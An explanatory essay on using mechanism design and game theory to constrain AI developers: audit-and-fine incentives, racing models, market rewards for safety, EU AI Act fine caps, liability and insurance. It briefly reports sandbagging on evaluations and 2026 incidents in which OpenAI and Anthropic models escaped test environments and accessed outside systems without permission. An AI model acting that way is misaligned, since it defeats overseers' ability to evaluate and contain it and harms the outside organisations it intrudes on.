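# Mechanism design and game theory as tools for constraining AI developers, deployers and users

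## What is a mechanism, and how could one restrain an AI company?

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people would bring about a chosen outcome, even though they know things the designer does not. Most economic analysis instead starts from a set of rules, such as a market or a tax, and predicts what people will do under them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began work on mechanism design in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Economists have since applied it to auctions, taxation, voting and the regulation of monopolies.

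Pollution control is a typical case. Companies know their cleanup costs, but the regulator does not. If the regulator is lenient with companies that have high costs, every company will claim high costs. The Nobel Prize website's overview, *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, describes the general remedy, which is to require a company that claims high costs to keep its activity low, so that not every company will want to make the claim.

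AI regulators face a similar problem with developers, who train AI models; deployers, who build those models into products or decision processes; and the users of those products and processes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems they ran into and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves. A regulator who wants developers to be careful therefore depends on people who know more than the regulator does and who may lose money by being frank.

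### Asking, auditing and fining

In economics, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good the result is for that player. A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, but driving on the right is not a dominant strategy, because it is the best choice only if other people do it too.

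A mechanism is a set of rules that set what each actor may do and what happens as a result. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes Hurwicz's formulation, in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A message could be a bid in an auction or a developer's statement that its model is safe.

Suppose a developer has trained a model and knows whether it is risky, but the regulator does not. A risky model needs safeguards that cost $10 million, and a safe one needs none. Economists call an actor's private information about itself its type, so this developer's type is either risky or safe. The regulator wants risky models to have safeguards without making developers waste money on safe ones.

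The simplest mechanism is for the regulator to ask each developer whether its model is risky. A developer that answers "risky" must install the safeguards, and one that answers "safe" may release its model as it is. Answering "safe" saves a developer with a risky model 10 and costs it nothing, so every developer says "safe" and the regulator learns nothing.

Now let the regulator audit a quarter of the "safe" claims at random and fine the developer 60 if the model turns out to be risky. A liar still saves 10, but loses 60 with probability 1/4, which comes to 15 on average. That average is the expected penalty: the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. Since 15 is more than 10, the truth pays. The rules are now incentive-compatible, meaning that each actor does best by reporting truthfully or complying. If the regulator cuts the audits to one claim in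 ten, the expected penalty drops to 6 and lying pays again. With a fine of 60 the switch comes at one audit in six. In general, writing $p$ for the audit chance, $F$ for the fine and $c$ for the cost of the safeguards, honesty requires

$$pF > c.$$

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out a much more general version, with many agents and any number of types. Their main illustrations are welfare and credit, for instance an American benefit open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. An agent who falsely reports type $k$ expects to get

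$$\text{pay}(k) - p_k\,\text{pen}(k),$$

where $\text{pay}(k)$ is what that report earns, $p_k$ the chance of an audit and $\text{pen}(k)$ the penalty. Each agent compares the best available lie with what the truth would earn. The population then splits at a threshold: agents to whom the truth pays more than the best lie are honest, and agents below that line all make whichever false claim pays best. In the audit policies that Das and colleagues construct, the rule-maker spends nothing on claims too modest to be worth faking. In the developer example, the regulator can likewise leave alone anyone who answers "risky", at least for now.

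### When the audit makes mistakes

The example so far has assumed a perfect audit. If the audit instead wrongly fails a safe model one time in ten, an honest developer with a safe model loses 60 with probability 1/4 × 1/10, or 1.5 on average. A developer that expected to earn only 1 from the model will not release it. For this firm, the rules violate the participation constraint, the requirement that actors prefer being under the rules to staying out or leaving.

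The regulator can reduce this loss but not eliminate it. The expected penalty must exceed 10 to deter lying, and an honest developer loses a tenth of that penalty on average because of audit errors. The honest developer's expected loss is therefore more than 1, whatever combination of audit frequency and fines the regulator chooses. A firm with a safe model and a profit margin smaller than this loss would expect to lose money.

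*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models AI regulation around the same two demands. The regulator can query a provider's system only from outside and must judge it on a finite sample of behaviour, so a system that fails on one sample might pass on another. Providers pay a fee to enter the market. Compliant providers must expect to earn more than the fee, and non-compliant providers must expect not to earn it back. Whether a regulator can satisfy both demands depends on how it writes the requirement, which matters most for licences.

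### When developers share a regulator

A developer that faces a fixed audit rate has a dominant strategy, because its best answer doesn't depend on what other developers do. With a limited audit budget, the best answer can depend on the others' answers. Suppose twenty developers all have risky models, and the regulator can afford two audits, which it draws at random from those who say "safe". If all twenty say "safe", each has a 1/10 chance of being audited and an expected penalty of 6, so none gains by admitting the risk alone at a cost of 10. If all twenty admit the risk, a developer that lied alone would certainly be audited and lose 60. Both situations are equilibria, so the industry could settle into either one under the same rules.

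The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that incentive compatibility guarantees that telling the truth is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In 1977, Maskin worked out when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one. Das and colleagues instead assume that the agents will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the rule-maker, possibly a dishonest one, and they choose the audit rates that give the best result in that case. This seems the more prudent assumption for an industry of a few large firms that watch each other closely.

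### Hidden information and hidden action

How risky the model is and whether the developer ran the promised tests are different kinds of secret. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called the first hidden information and the second hidden action. The older names, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance. People buying life insurance have hidden information if they know more than the insurer about their chance of dying young. A doctor whose diligence the patient cannot check takes a hidden action, as does a polluter whom society cannot fully monitor.

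The developer example contains both once the regulator stops assuming that safeguards are in place. A developer could admit that its model is risky, receive permission to release it, and then quietly skip the safeguards, which saves the same 10. The regulator therefore also has to check whether developers who answer "risky" have safeguards, and the same calculation of audit chance and fine applies.

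The two problems can also call for opposite remedies. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows this with a manager who runs a project on other people's money. In the hidden-action version, the project succeeds half the time if the manager is diligent and a quarter of the time if he abuses his position, but the abuse brings him private benefits worth 30. Nobody can see which he does, so his pay can depend only on the result. Diligence raises the chance of success by 1/4, so to make up for the 30 he gives up, he must be at least 120 better off after a success than after a failure. In the hidden-information version, the chance of success depends on the manager's talent, which only he knows. Here it is enough to pay him only for his time, whatever the result, because an untalented manager then gains nothing by posing as a talented one.

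So a large stake in the result gives people a reason to work hard but also a reason to hide the truth, and flat pay removes both incentives. Myerson applies this to private property, which encourages people to look after things but gives them diverging interests and so makes honest communication harder. An AI developer with a large stake in its model is plausibly in the same position, with reason both to make the model work and to keep quiet about what it finds.

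### The revelation principle

Besides questions and audits, a regulator could use deposits, staged licences, negotiations, or any mixture of these, which leaves too many possibilities to examine one by one. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a mechanism with the same outcome in which participants only report their types and telling the truth is an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, later extended it.

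The proof starts with any mechanism, however convoluted, and the strategies that participants follow in equilibrium, including any lies. It then adds a mediator. Each participant tells the mediator their type in confidence, and the mediator plays the strategy that this type would have played, so the outcome is the same as before. A participant could gain by lying to the mediator only if they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original game, and in an equilibrium nobody can.

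If a regulator asks developers whether their models are safe but never audits them, then in equilibrium every developer says "safe" and none installs safeguards. By the revelation principle, this mechanism has a truthful equivalent, in which the regulator asks each developer about its model and lets it release without safeguards whatever the answer. Developers then have no reason to lie, but the public is no safer. The principle is useful for ruling outcomes out, because if no truthful mechanism can reach an outcome, no mechanism can.

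A better-worded questionnaire or an unenforced pledge could not replace the audit. Given the result above, we only need to check truthful mechanisms in which the developer's answer alone decides what happens. Both types of developer dislike paying 10 equally, so both prefer whichever answer costs them less. They would both answer honestly only if the two answers cost exactly the same. The regulator needs something that differs between risky and safe models, such as evidence from an audit or a burden that is heavier for one type of developer than for the other.

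Designers also use the principle on harder problems. They write the incentive and participation constraints as inequalities, find the best truthful mechanism that satisfies them, and then turn it into something an institution could run. Even the best mechanism usually falls short of the ideal. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism that leaves every participant at least as well off can achieve full efficiency. In Myerson's small example of one buyer and one seller, each with two possible valuations, the best feasible plan still misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. In the audit example, the shortfalls are the cost of the audits and the honest firms that stay away. It makes sense to compare a proposed AI rule with other feasible rules, since no regulator already knows every developer's type.

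### What the example takes for granted

An audit chance of 1/4 and a fine of 60 restrain the developer only if it weighs the gain from lying against the risk of a fine roughly as the regulator expects. An executive who thinks the chance of getting caught is 1/20 will lie under rules that would deter a better-informed one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees work through incentives, do not physically stop anyone from deploying a system, and assume rational providers. Money may also be too narrow a measure. Arrow pointed out that professional ethics and reputation do much to keep people in line, and that the standard models leave them out.

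The mechanism also needs evidence that an auditor can observe. If audits miss one risky model in three, the expected penalty falls from 15 to 10 and telling the truth no longer has an advantage. This is already a concern for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current evaluation methods as unreliable because models can reach correct answers on benchmarks through shortcuts, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and in experiments some models have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

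The fine has to be collectable, since a fine of 60 does little to deter a firm that has only 5. The rule-maker also has to keep its word, because developers who expect it to skip the audits will act as if there were none. Das and colleagues assume that the rule-maker commits to its audit policy in advance, and Myerson defines his mediator as trustworthy.

Finally, the developer must have no better option elsewhere. If moving to a country without such rules costs 8, a developer with a risky model will move rather than spend 10 on safeguards, whatever the audit rate or fine at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this practice, regulatory arbitrage, among the obstacles to governing AI across borders. The questions below cover these assumptions in turn, starting with how developers calculate when racing one another.

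## Why would developers cut safety when all of them would prefer caution?

A developer that prefers caution may still cut safety because it fears a less careful rival will finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries might agree to halt work on superintelligence, credits them with the first formal model of such a race to the bottom.

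In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $q$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability $q$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. Here $e$ measures enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

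Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in a rival's place is worth $qe$, so the team gains $\varepsilon qe/\mu$. But the team wins one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

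$$q = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 1/2 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team can expect a payoff of 1/4, although both could expect 1/2 if they chose complete safety. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

Surprisingly, this race becomes more dangerous if the two hostile teams each learn their own capability. Each then chooses a safety level of half its capability, since weaker teams have to take more risk to stand a chance. That level is below 1/2 for all but the most capable team possible, and the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

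### A race with many rounds

Armstrong and colleagues' teams make a single choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race of many rounds, in which two developers also earn money along the way. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. The race depends on six quantities:

- $c$, the cost of safety, which a developer pays in each round that it works safely
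- $s$, the speed of unsafe work, where safe work has a speed of 1
- $b$, the market income in each round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed
- $B$, the prize for finishing first, which they split if they tie
- $W$, the number of rounds that a safe developer needs to finish
- $p_r$, the chance that a disaster wipes out everything a developer has earned, if it always worked unsafely

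The researchers' standard example has $c=1$, $b=4$, $s=1.5$, $B=10{,}000$ and $W=100$. Here the chance of disaster is set to 0.5. The payoffs below are averages per round and follow the slightly simpler version of the game in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020).

Two safe developers tie, so each gets half the prize, worth 50 per round. Each also earns 2 from the market and spends 1 on safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100, so the whole prize is worth 150 per round to it. It also earns 2.4 from the market, for a total of 152.4, but it loses everything half the time, which reduces its average to 76.2. Its safe rival earns 1.6 from the market and spends 1 on safety, leaving 0.6. Two unsafe developers would each get 75 from the prize and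 2 from the market, but the disaster risk halves that total to 38.5.

| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by working unsafely whatever the rival does, so unsafe work is a dominant strategy. Both end up with a payoff of 38.5, although both would prefer the 51 they would each get if both worked safely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

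### How much risk creates a dilemma?

When the prize is large, market income and safety costs hardly matter. Two safe developers then get about $B/2W$ each, and two unsafe ones get $(1-p_r)\,sB/2W$. Mutual safety is better for them if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s},$$

which is 0.33 in the example.

To predict what developers will actually do, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, and occasionally they experiment. In such a population, safe work spreads more easily than unsafe work if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets $B/2W$ from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets $(1-p_r)$ times $sB/W$ or $sB/2W$. Comparing the two averages gives

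$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s},$$

or 0.78 in the example.

These two thresholds separate three regions. Above 0.78, in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, unsafe work is so likely to end in ruin that developers learn to avoid it. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, developers take risks and are better off for it. Between the two thresholds, in the dilemma zone, developers would be better off if all of them worked safely, but they end up working unsafely. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the dilemma zone and warn that regulation could do harm in the innovation zone.

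Only part of the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, unsafe work is dominant only up to a disaster chance of about 0.67. At 0.7, a developer with a safe rival would get 45.7 from unsafe work and 51 from safe work. Mutual safety is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual risk-taking, and imitation tends to lead to risk-taking. In this case, a regulator might only need to convince each developer that the others will be careful, which should be easier than changing everyone's payoffs.

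More competitors make the problem worse, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model with uninformed teams. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones.

### Why copying a rival does not help

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A player who cheats gains once but loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game. Han and colleagues added developers who follow this strategy, but the thresholds stayed the same.

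Retaliation comes too late in this race. In the first round, an unsafe developer gets half a step ahead of a copier. From then on, both work unsafely at the same speed, so the unsafe developer keeps its lead to the finish and wins the whole 10,000 prize. Retaliation reduces only the unsafe developer's market income, lowering that developer's average payoff from 76.2 to 76.0. The copier gets about 2.0, compared with 0.6 for a developer that stays safe throughout.

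Detection can fail to deter unsafe developers for the same reason. In one version of the game, an unsafe developer may be caught and lose its market income for that round. Even if it were caught every round, its average payoff against a safe rival would fall only from 76.2 to 75. Mutual safety would be an equilibrium only if the expected penalty exceeded 25.2 per round. Penalties proportional to current sales may therefore have little effect on a developer racing for a much larger prize.

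Copying fails largely because the model assumes that a half-step lead wins the whole prize. If a developer that close behind still got half the prize, an unsafe developer would get only about 38.5 against a copier and would do better to stay safe and get 51. Copying also helps in Han and colleagues' slow races, where the prize is so distant that market income matters more. With a million rounds instead of 100 and no detection, copiers do better than unsafe developers once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.25, while developers who are always safe do better only once it exceeds 0.64. AI companies sell products throughout the race, and a company that comes second can keep many of its customers, so real races probably fall somewhere between the winner-takes-all case and these two.

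### Who bears the cost of a disaster?

In the payoff table, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which it harms both developers. This did not change the thresholds in the fast race, because a safe developer that is losing the race to an unsafe one has a payoff of only 0.6 at stake.

Neither version includes harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the developers' average payoff. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them.

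Outsiders are easy to add. Suppose that a disaster costs them $k$ times as much as it costs the developer. Each of two unsafe developers then contributes $(1-p_r-kp_r)\,sB/2W$ to society as a whole, compared with $B/2W$ for a safe one. Risk-taking is good for society only if

$$p_r < \frac{1-1/s}{1+k}.$$

Without harm to outsiders, the limit is 0.33, as before. If outsiders lose as much as the developer, it falls to 0.17, and if they lose nine times as much, it falls to 0.03. The developers' own payoffs don't change, so they still drift into unsafe work at any disaster chance up to 0.78. The dilemma zone now covers most of what was the innovation zone, so the warning against regulating the innovation zone is much weaker. Outsiders may also benefit from faster AI. If their benefits grow with the prize, the limit rises again but stays below 0.33.

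Making developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders would not always end the race. In the original table, the developers race even though no outsider loses anything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise treats harm to outsiders and competition between developers as separate causes of racing.

The risk of a disaster that would ruin every developer can give each of them a selfish reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is racing. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses at some point to let safety research or its rival catch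 up. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing.

Shared disasters matter more here than in Han and colleagues' game because both firms earn profits throughout, so the trailing firm also has something to lose. But each firm counts only its own lost profits, so they may race at levels of risk that the rest of society would reject. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they considered losses to society.

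Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to one another and use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for transparency is more convincing because real developers do respond to one another.

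### Do people and companies behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the race in pairs. It lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Unsafe work was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

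The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People often chose unsafe work even at 90%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move, with people more likely to work unsafely after the rival had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. These patterns need confirmation because the researchers looked for them after their planned comparisons had found nothing. Players in an experiment also have far less at stake than companies. Still, the results suggest that fear of a rival can matter more than the size of the risk, whereas in Han and colleagues' model a high enough risk makes developers careful.

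There is also some evidence that developers would prefer mutual caution, as the table assumes. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes strong competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday.

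The race model predicts such statements, but they are easy to make, and a company may mainly hope that its rivals will slow down. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead disputes the payoffs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it sacrifices safety, the advantage of winning may be smaller than people think, and racing makes rivals more likely to race too. If this is right, the 76.2 in the table is too high, and developers are making a mistake rather than facing a dilemma. Persuasion might then achieve more than penalties, but until they are persuaded, developers who believe in a huge prize will act as though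 the table were correct.

### When customers pay for safety

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much the market would reward safety without a regulator. In the paper's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but its bad answers damage their reputations or lead to fines. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer. Because the developer bargains with each agency over the price of access, it can charge more for a safer product even if nobody blames the developer for accidents.

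A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. Tsoy finds that competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But more competition does not always lead to more safety, because it also reduces each firm's sales, so the firm gains less from making its product safer. By Tsoy's formulas, as two firms' products become more alike, the firms' safety target first falls, then starts to rise once the products are about two-thirds of the way to being interchangeable. It never returns to its level without competition. Adding more firms also lowers the target.

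Safety training benefits all of a developer's customers at once, so a developer with more customers gains more from investing in it. But the developer bargains with customers one at a time and receives only part of what the training is worth to them. It may therefore invest too little, even though its customers would pay for more if they could act together.

Tsoy also considers several developers selling to the same firms. If switching between developers is costly, Tsoy expects them to charge lower access fees but invest just as much in safety. This is consistent with Han and colleagues, since Tsoy's developers gain nothing from finishing first. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of the market.

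The market is most likely to reward safety when accidents are common and clearly hurt the firm that sells the product, as with a travel agency's chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. A developer that delays a release to test for such harms may lose market share to a less careful competitor.

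## How large must a penalty be, and what if it cannot be collected?

Where customers do not reward safety, a regulator can try to make carelessness cost more than it saves. The economist Gary Becker gave the arithmetic of the audit example a general form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The expected penalty has to exceed whatever the firm gains from the violation, $G$, so with a chance $p$ of punishment the fine $F$ must satisfy

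$$F > \frac{G}{p}.$$

To deter a violation worth $10 million to the violator, a fine must exceed $20 million if the regulator catches half of all violators, and $1 billion if it catches one in a hundred.

Becker wanted firms to pay, on average, for the harm $H$ they do to others, not to stop every violation. This requires a fine of $H/p$. If a violation earns the firm 10 and costs other people 100, and the regulator catches a quarter of violators, a fine just above 40 would deter this firm, but Becker's rule gives 400. The higher fine is safer when the regulator does not know what a violation is worth to the firm, because it deters every firm that would gain less than 100. AI regulators usually do not know this, since outsiders can only guess what a company would gain by finishing first.

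Becker also pointed out that catching violators uses resources, whereas a fine mostly transfers money. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to inspect very rarely and impose enormous fines, but laws cap fines, firms have limited assets, and an executive may ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment. Low detection has also weakened New York City's fines for employers that use unaudited hiring software.

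### When the law caps the fine

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If breaking the rules would let this firm finish first, and finishing first is worth $1 billion, the chance of punishment must be at least 67% to deter it. If finishing first is worth $2 billion, the firm gains $500 million even if punishment is certain.

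The €15 million figure matters only for companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30% of turnover. The maximum fine is therefore smallest, as a share of turnover, for the developers with the most to gain from a race.

A 67% chance is also hard to reach, because the Commission has to notice the violation, prove it, impose the maximum fine and win any appeal. If it has an 80% chance of noticing the violation and an 80% chance of proving it and winning any appeal, the combined chance is only 64%. If it tends to impose half the maximum, no detection rate is high enough. A firm that already expects the maximum fine for skipping one safety test would also expect no further fine for skipping the rest.

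Delay also reduces the present value of a fine. A firm that discounts future money by 10% a year would treat $1.5 billion due in five years as about $930 million today, which is less than the $1 billion it hoped to gain. Ireland's privacy regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes anything. The Commission is better placed to collect, since companies that challenge its fines normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which could cost a large developer far more than 3% of its revenue.

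### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. Its first cases concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and accessed three outside organisations without permission.

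OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that such requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

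Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the two companies, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. This uncertainty weakens deterrence even before a court settles it. If the firm with $50 billion in revenue thinks there is an even chance that the exemption protects it, its expected penalty is at most $750 million, even if the violation is certain to be detected. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so these cases provide little evidence of how often the Commission would detect an incident that a developer kept quiet.

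### When the firm cannot pay

Even without the legal cap, a firm cannot lose more than it has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay, or cannot be made to pay, the penalty it would owe.

Suppose that safeguards costing $10 million would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. They prevent $50 million of harm on average, so they are well worth buying. But a firm with assets of $1.5 billion can lose only $1.5 billion in a disaster, even if the law holds it responsible for everything. The safeguards reduce its expected loss by 0.5% of that sum, or $7.5 million, and it does better to go without them. In general, if safeguards cost $c$ and reduce the chance of disaster by $d$, a firm with assets $A$ will install them only if

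$$d \times \min(A,H) > c.$$

The firm in the example would need assets of more than $2 billion.

Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth, which limits deterrence for large companies as well as start-ups. A company worth $500 billion would take into account only a tenth of the damage from a $5 trillion disaster. Bankruptcy is equally bad for its shareholders whether the damage is slightly more than the company can pay or a hundred times as much. After the worst disasters, there might be no working court to collect a penalty. A penalty can deter harms on this scale only if it is imposed before the harm occurs.

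### Strict liability and near misses

People injured by an AI system can sue for damages, which add to any regulatory penalty. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the developer took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so courts need not decide what reasonable care means for a new kind of model. Developers also have a reason to consider precautions that no outsider has thought of. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, extends a form of strict liability to software, including AI. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

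Strict liability does not increase a firm's assets, and Shavell found that it can make a judgment-proof firm less careful than negligence would. In the example, a firm that installs the safeguards under a negligence rule owes nothing after a disaster. Installing them therefore removes its whole expected loss of $15 million (1% of $1.5 billion), which is more than the safeguards cost, so the firm buys them. Under strict liability, they were worth only $7.5 million to the firm. Negligence loses this advantage if courts can't tell whether a developer took enough care, which is likely while nobody agrees on how much care is enough.

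In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could plausibly have been an uncollectable catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect for the disaster after it happened. If such systems also cause a minor accident one time in twenty, punitive damages of $2 billion after each minor accident would make the developer's expected payment equal the $100 million of expected harm.

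The calculation works only if small accidents have the same causes as large ones and tend to come first. A system that behaves well until it can do great damage would produce no near misses to punish. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the right award is $20 billion. The rarer the near misses, the larger each award must be, so a firm with $1.5 billion again escapes part of the penalty.

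American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation paid to the victim. Developers facing these awards would have a strong reason to hide near misses, the events regulators most need to hear about.

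### What insurance can add

A government could instead require every developer to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with more money can pay for the harm. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $10 billion for the firm with $1.5 billion. If the insurer can see whether the firm has safeguards, a fair premium is $100 million without them and $50 million with them. Spending $10 million on safeguards then saves the firm $50 million in premiums, so its incentive matches the benefit to society.

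If the insurer cannot tell whether a firm has the safeguards, it has to charge the same premium with or without them. The safeguards then save the firm nothing, whereas without insurance they were worth $7.5 million to it. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful in this way. An AI insurer therefore needs much of the same access to models and test results as a regulator. It also has little history of losses to work from. Insurers usually rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a single flaw in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once.

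Many insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for the industry. For policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell cover for narrower AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower.

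In such a market, a legal requirement to carry $10 billion of cover would probably amount to a ban, while a $300 million requirement would leave 97% of a $10 billion disaster uncovered. The American nuclear industry gets more cover by pooling. Each reactor operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident at any reactor costs more than that, all operators must contribute. The pool comes to roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but the pool's cover would still be limited.

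### Penalties on executives

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but managers make the decisions and may earn large bonuses for moving quickly. Prosecuting managers puts the penalty on the people who decide, and the threat of prison deters them even if the company has no money. Fining managers is a weaker deterrent because companies can often reimburse them or buy insurance that covers the fines.

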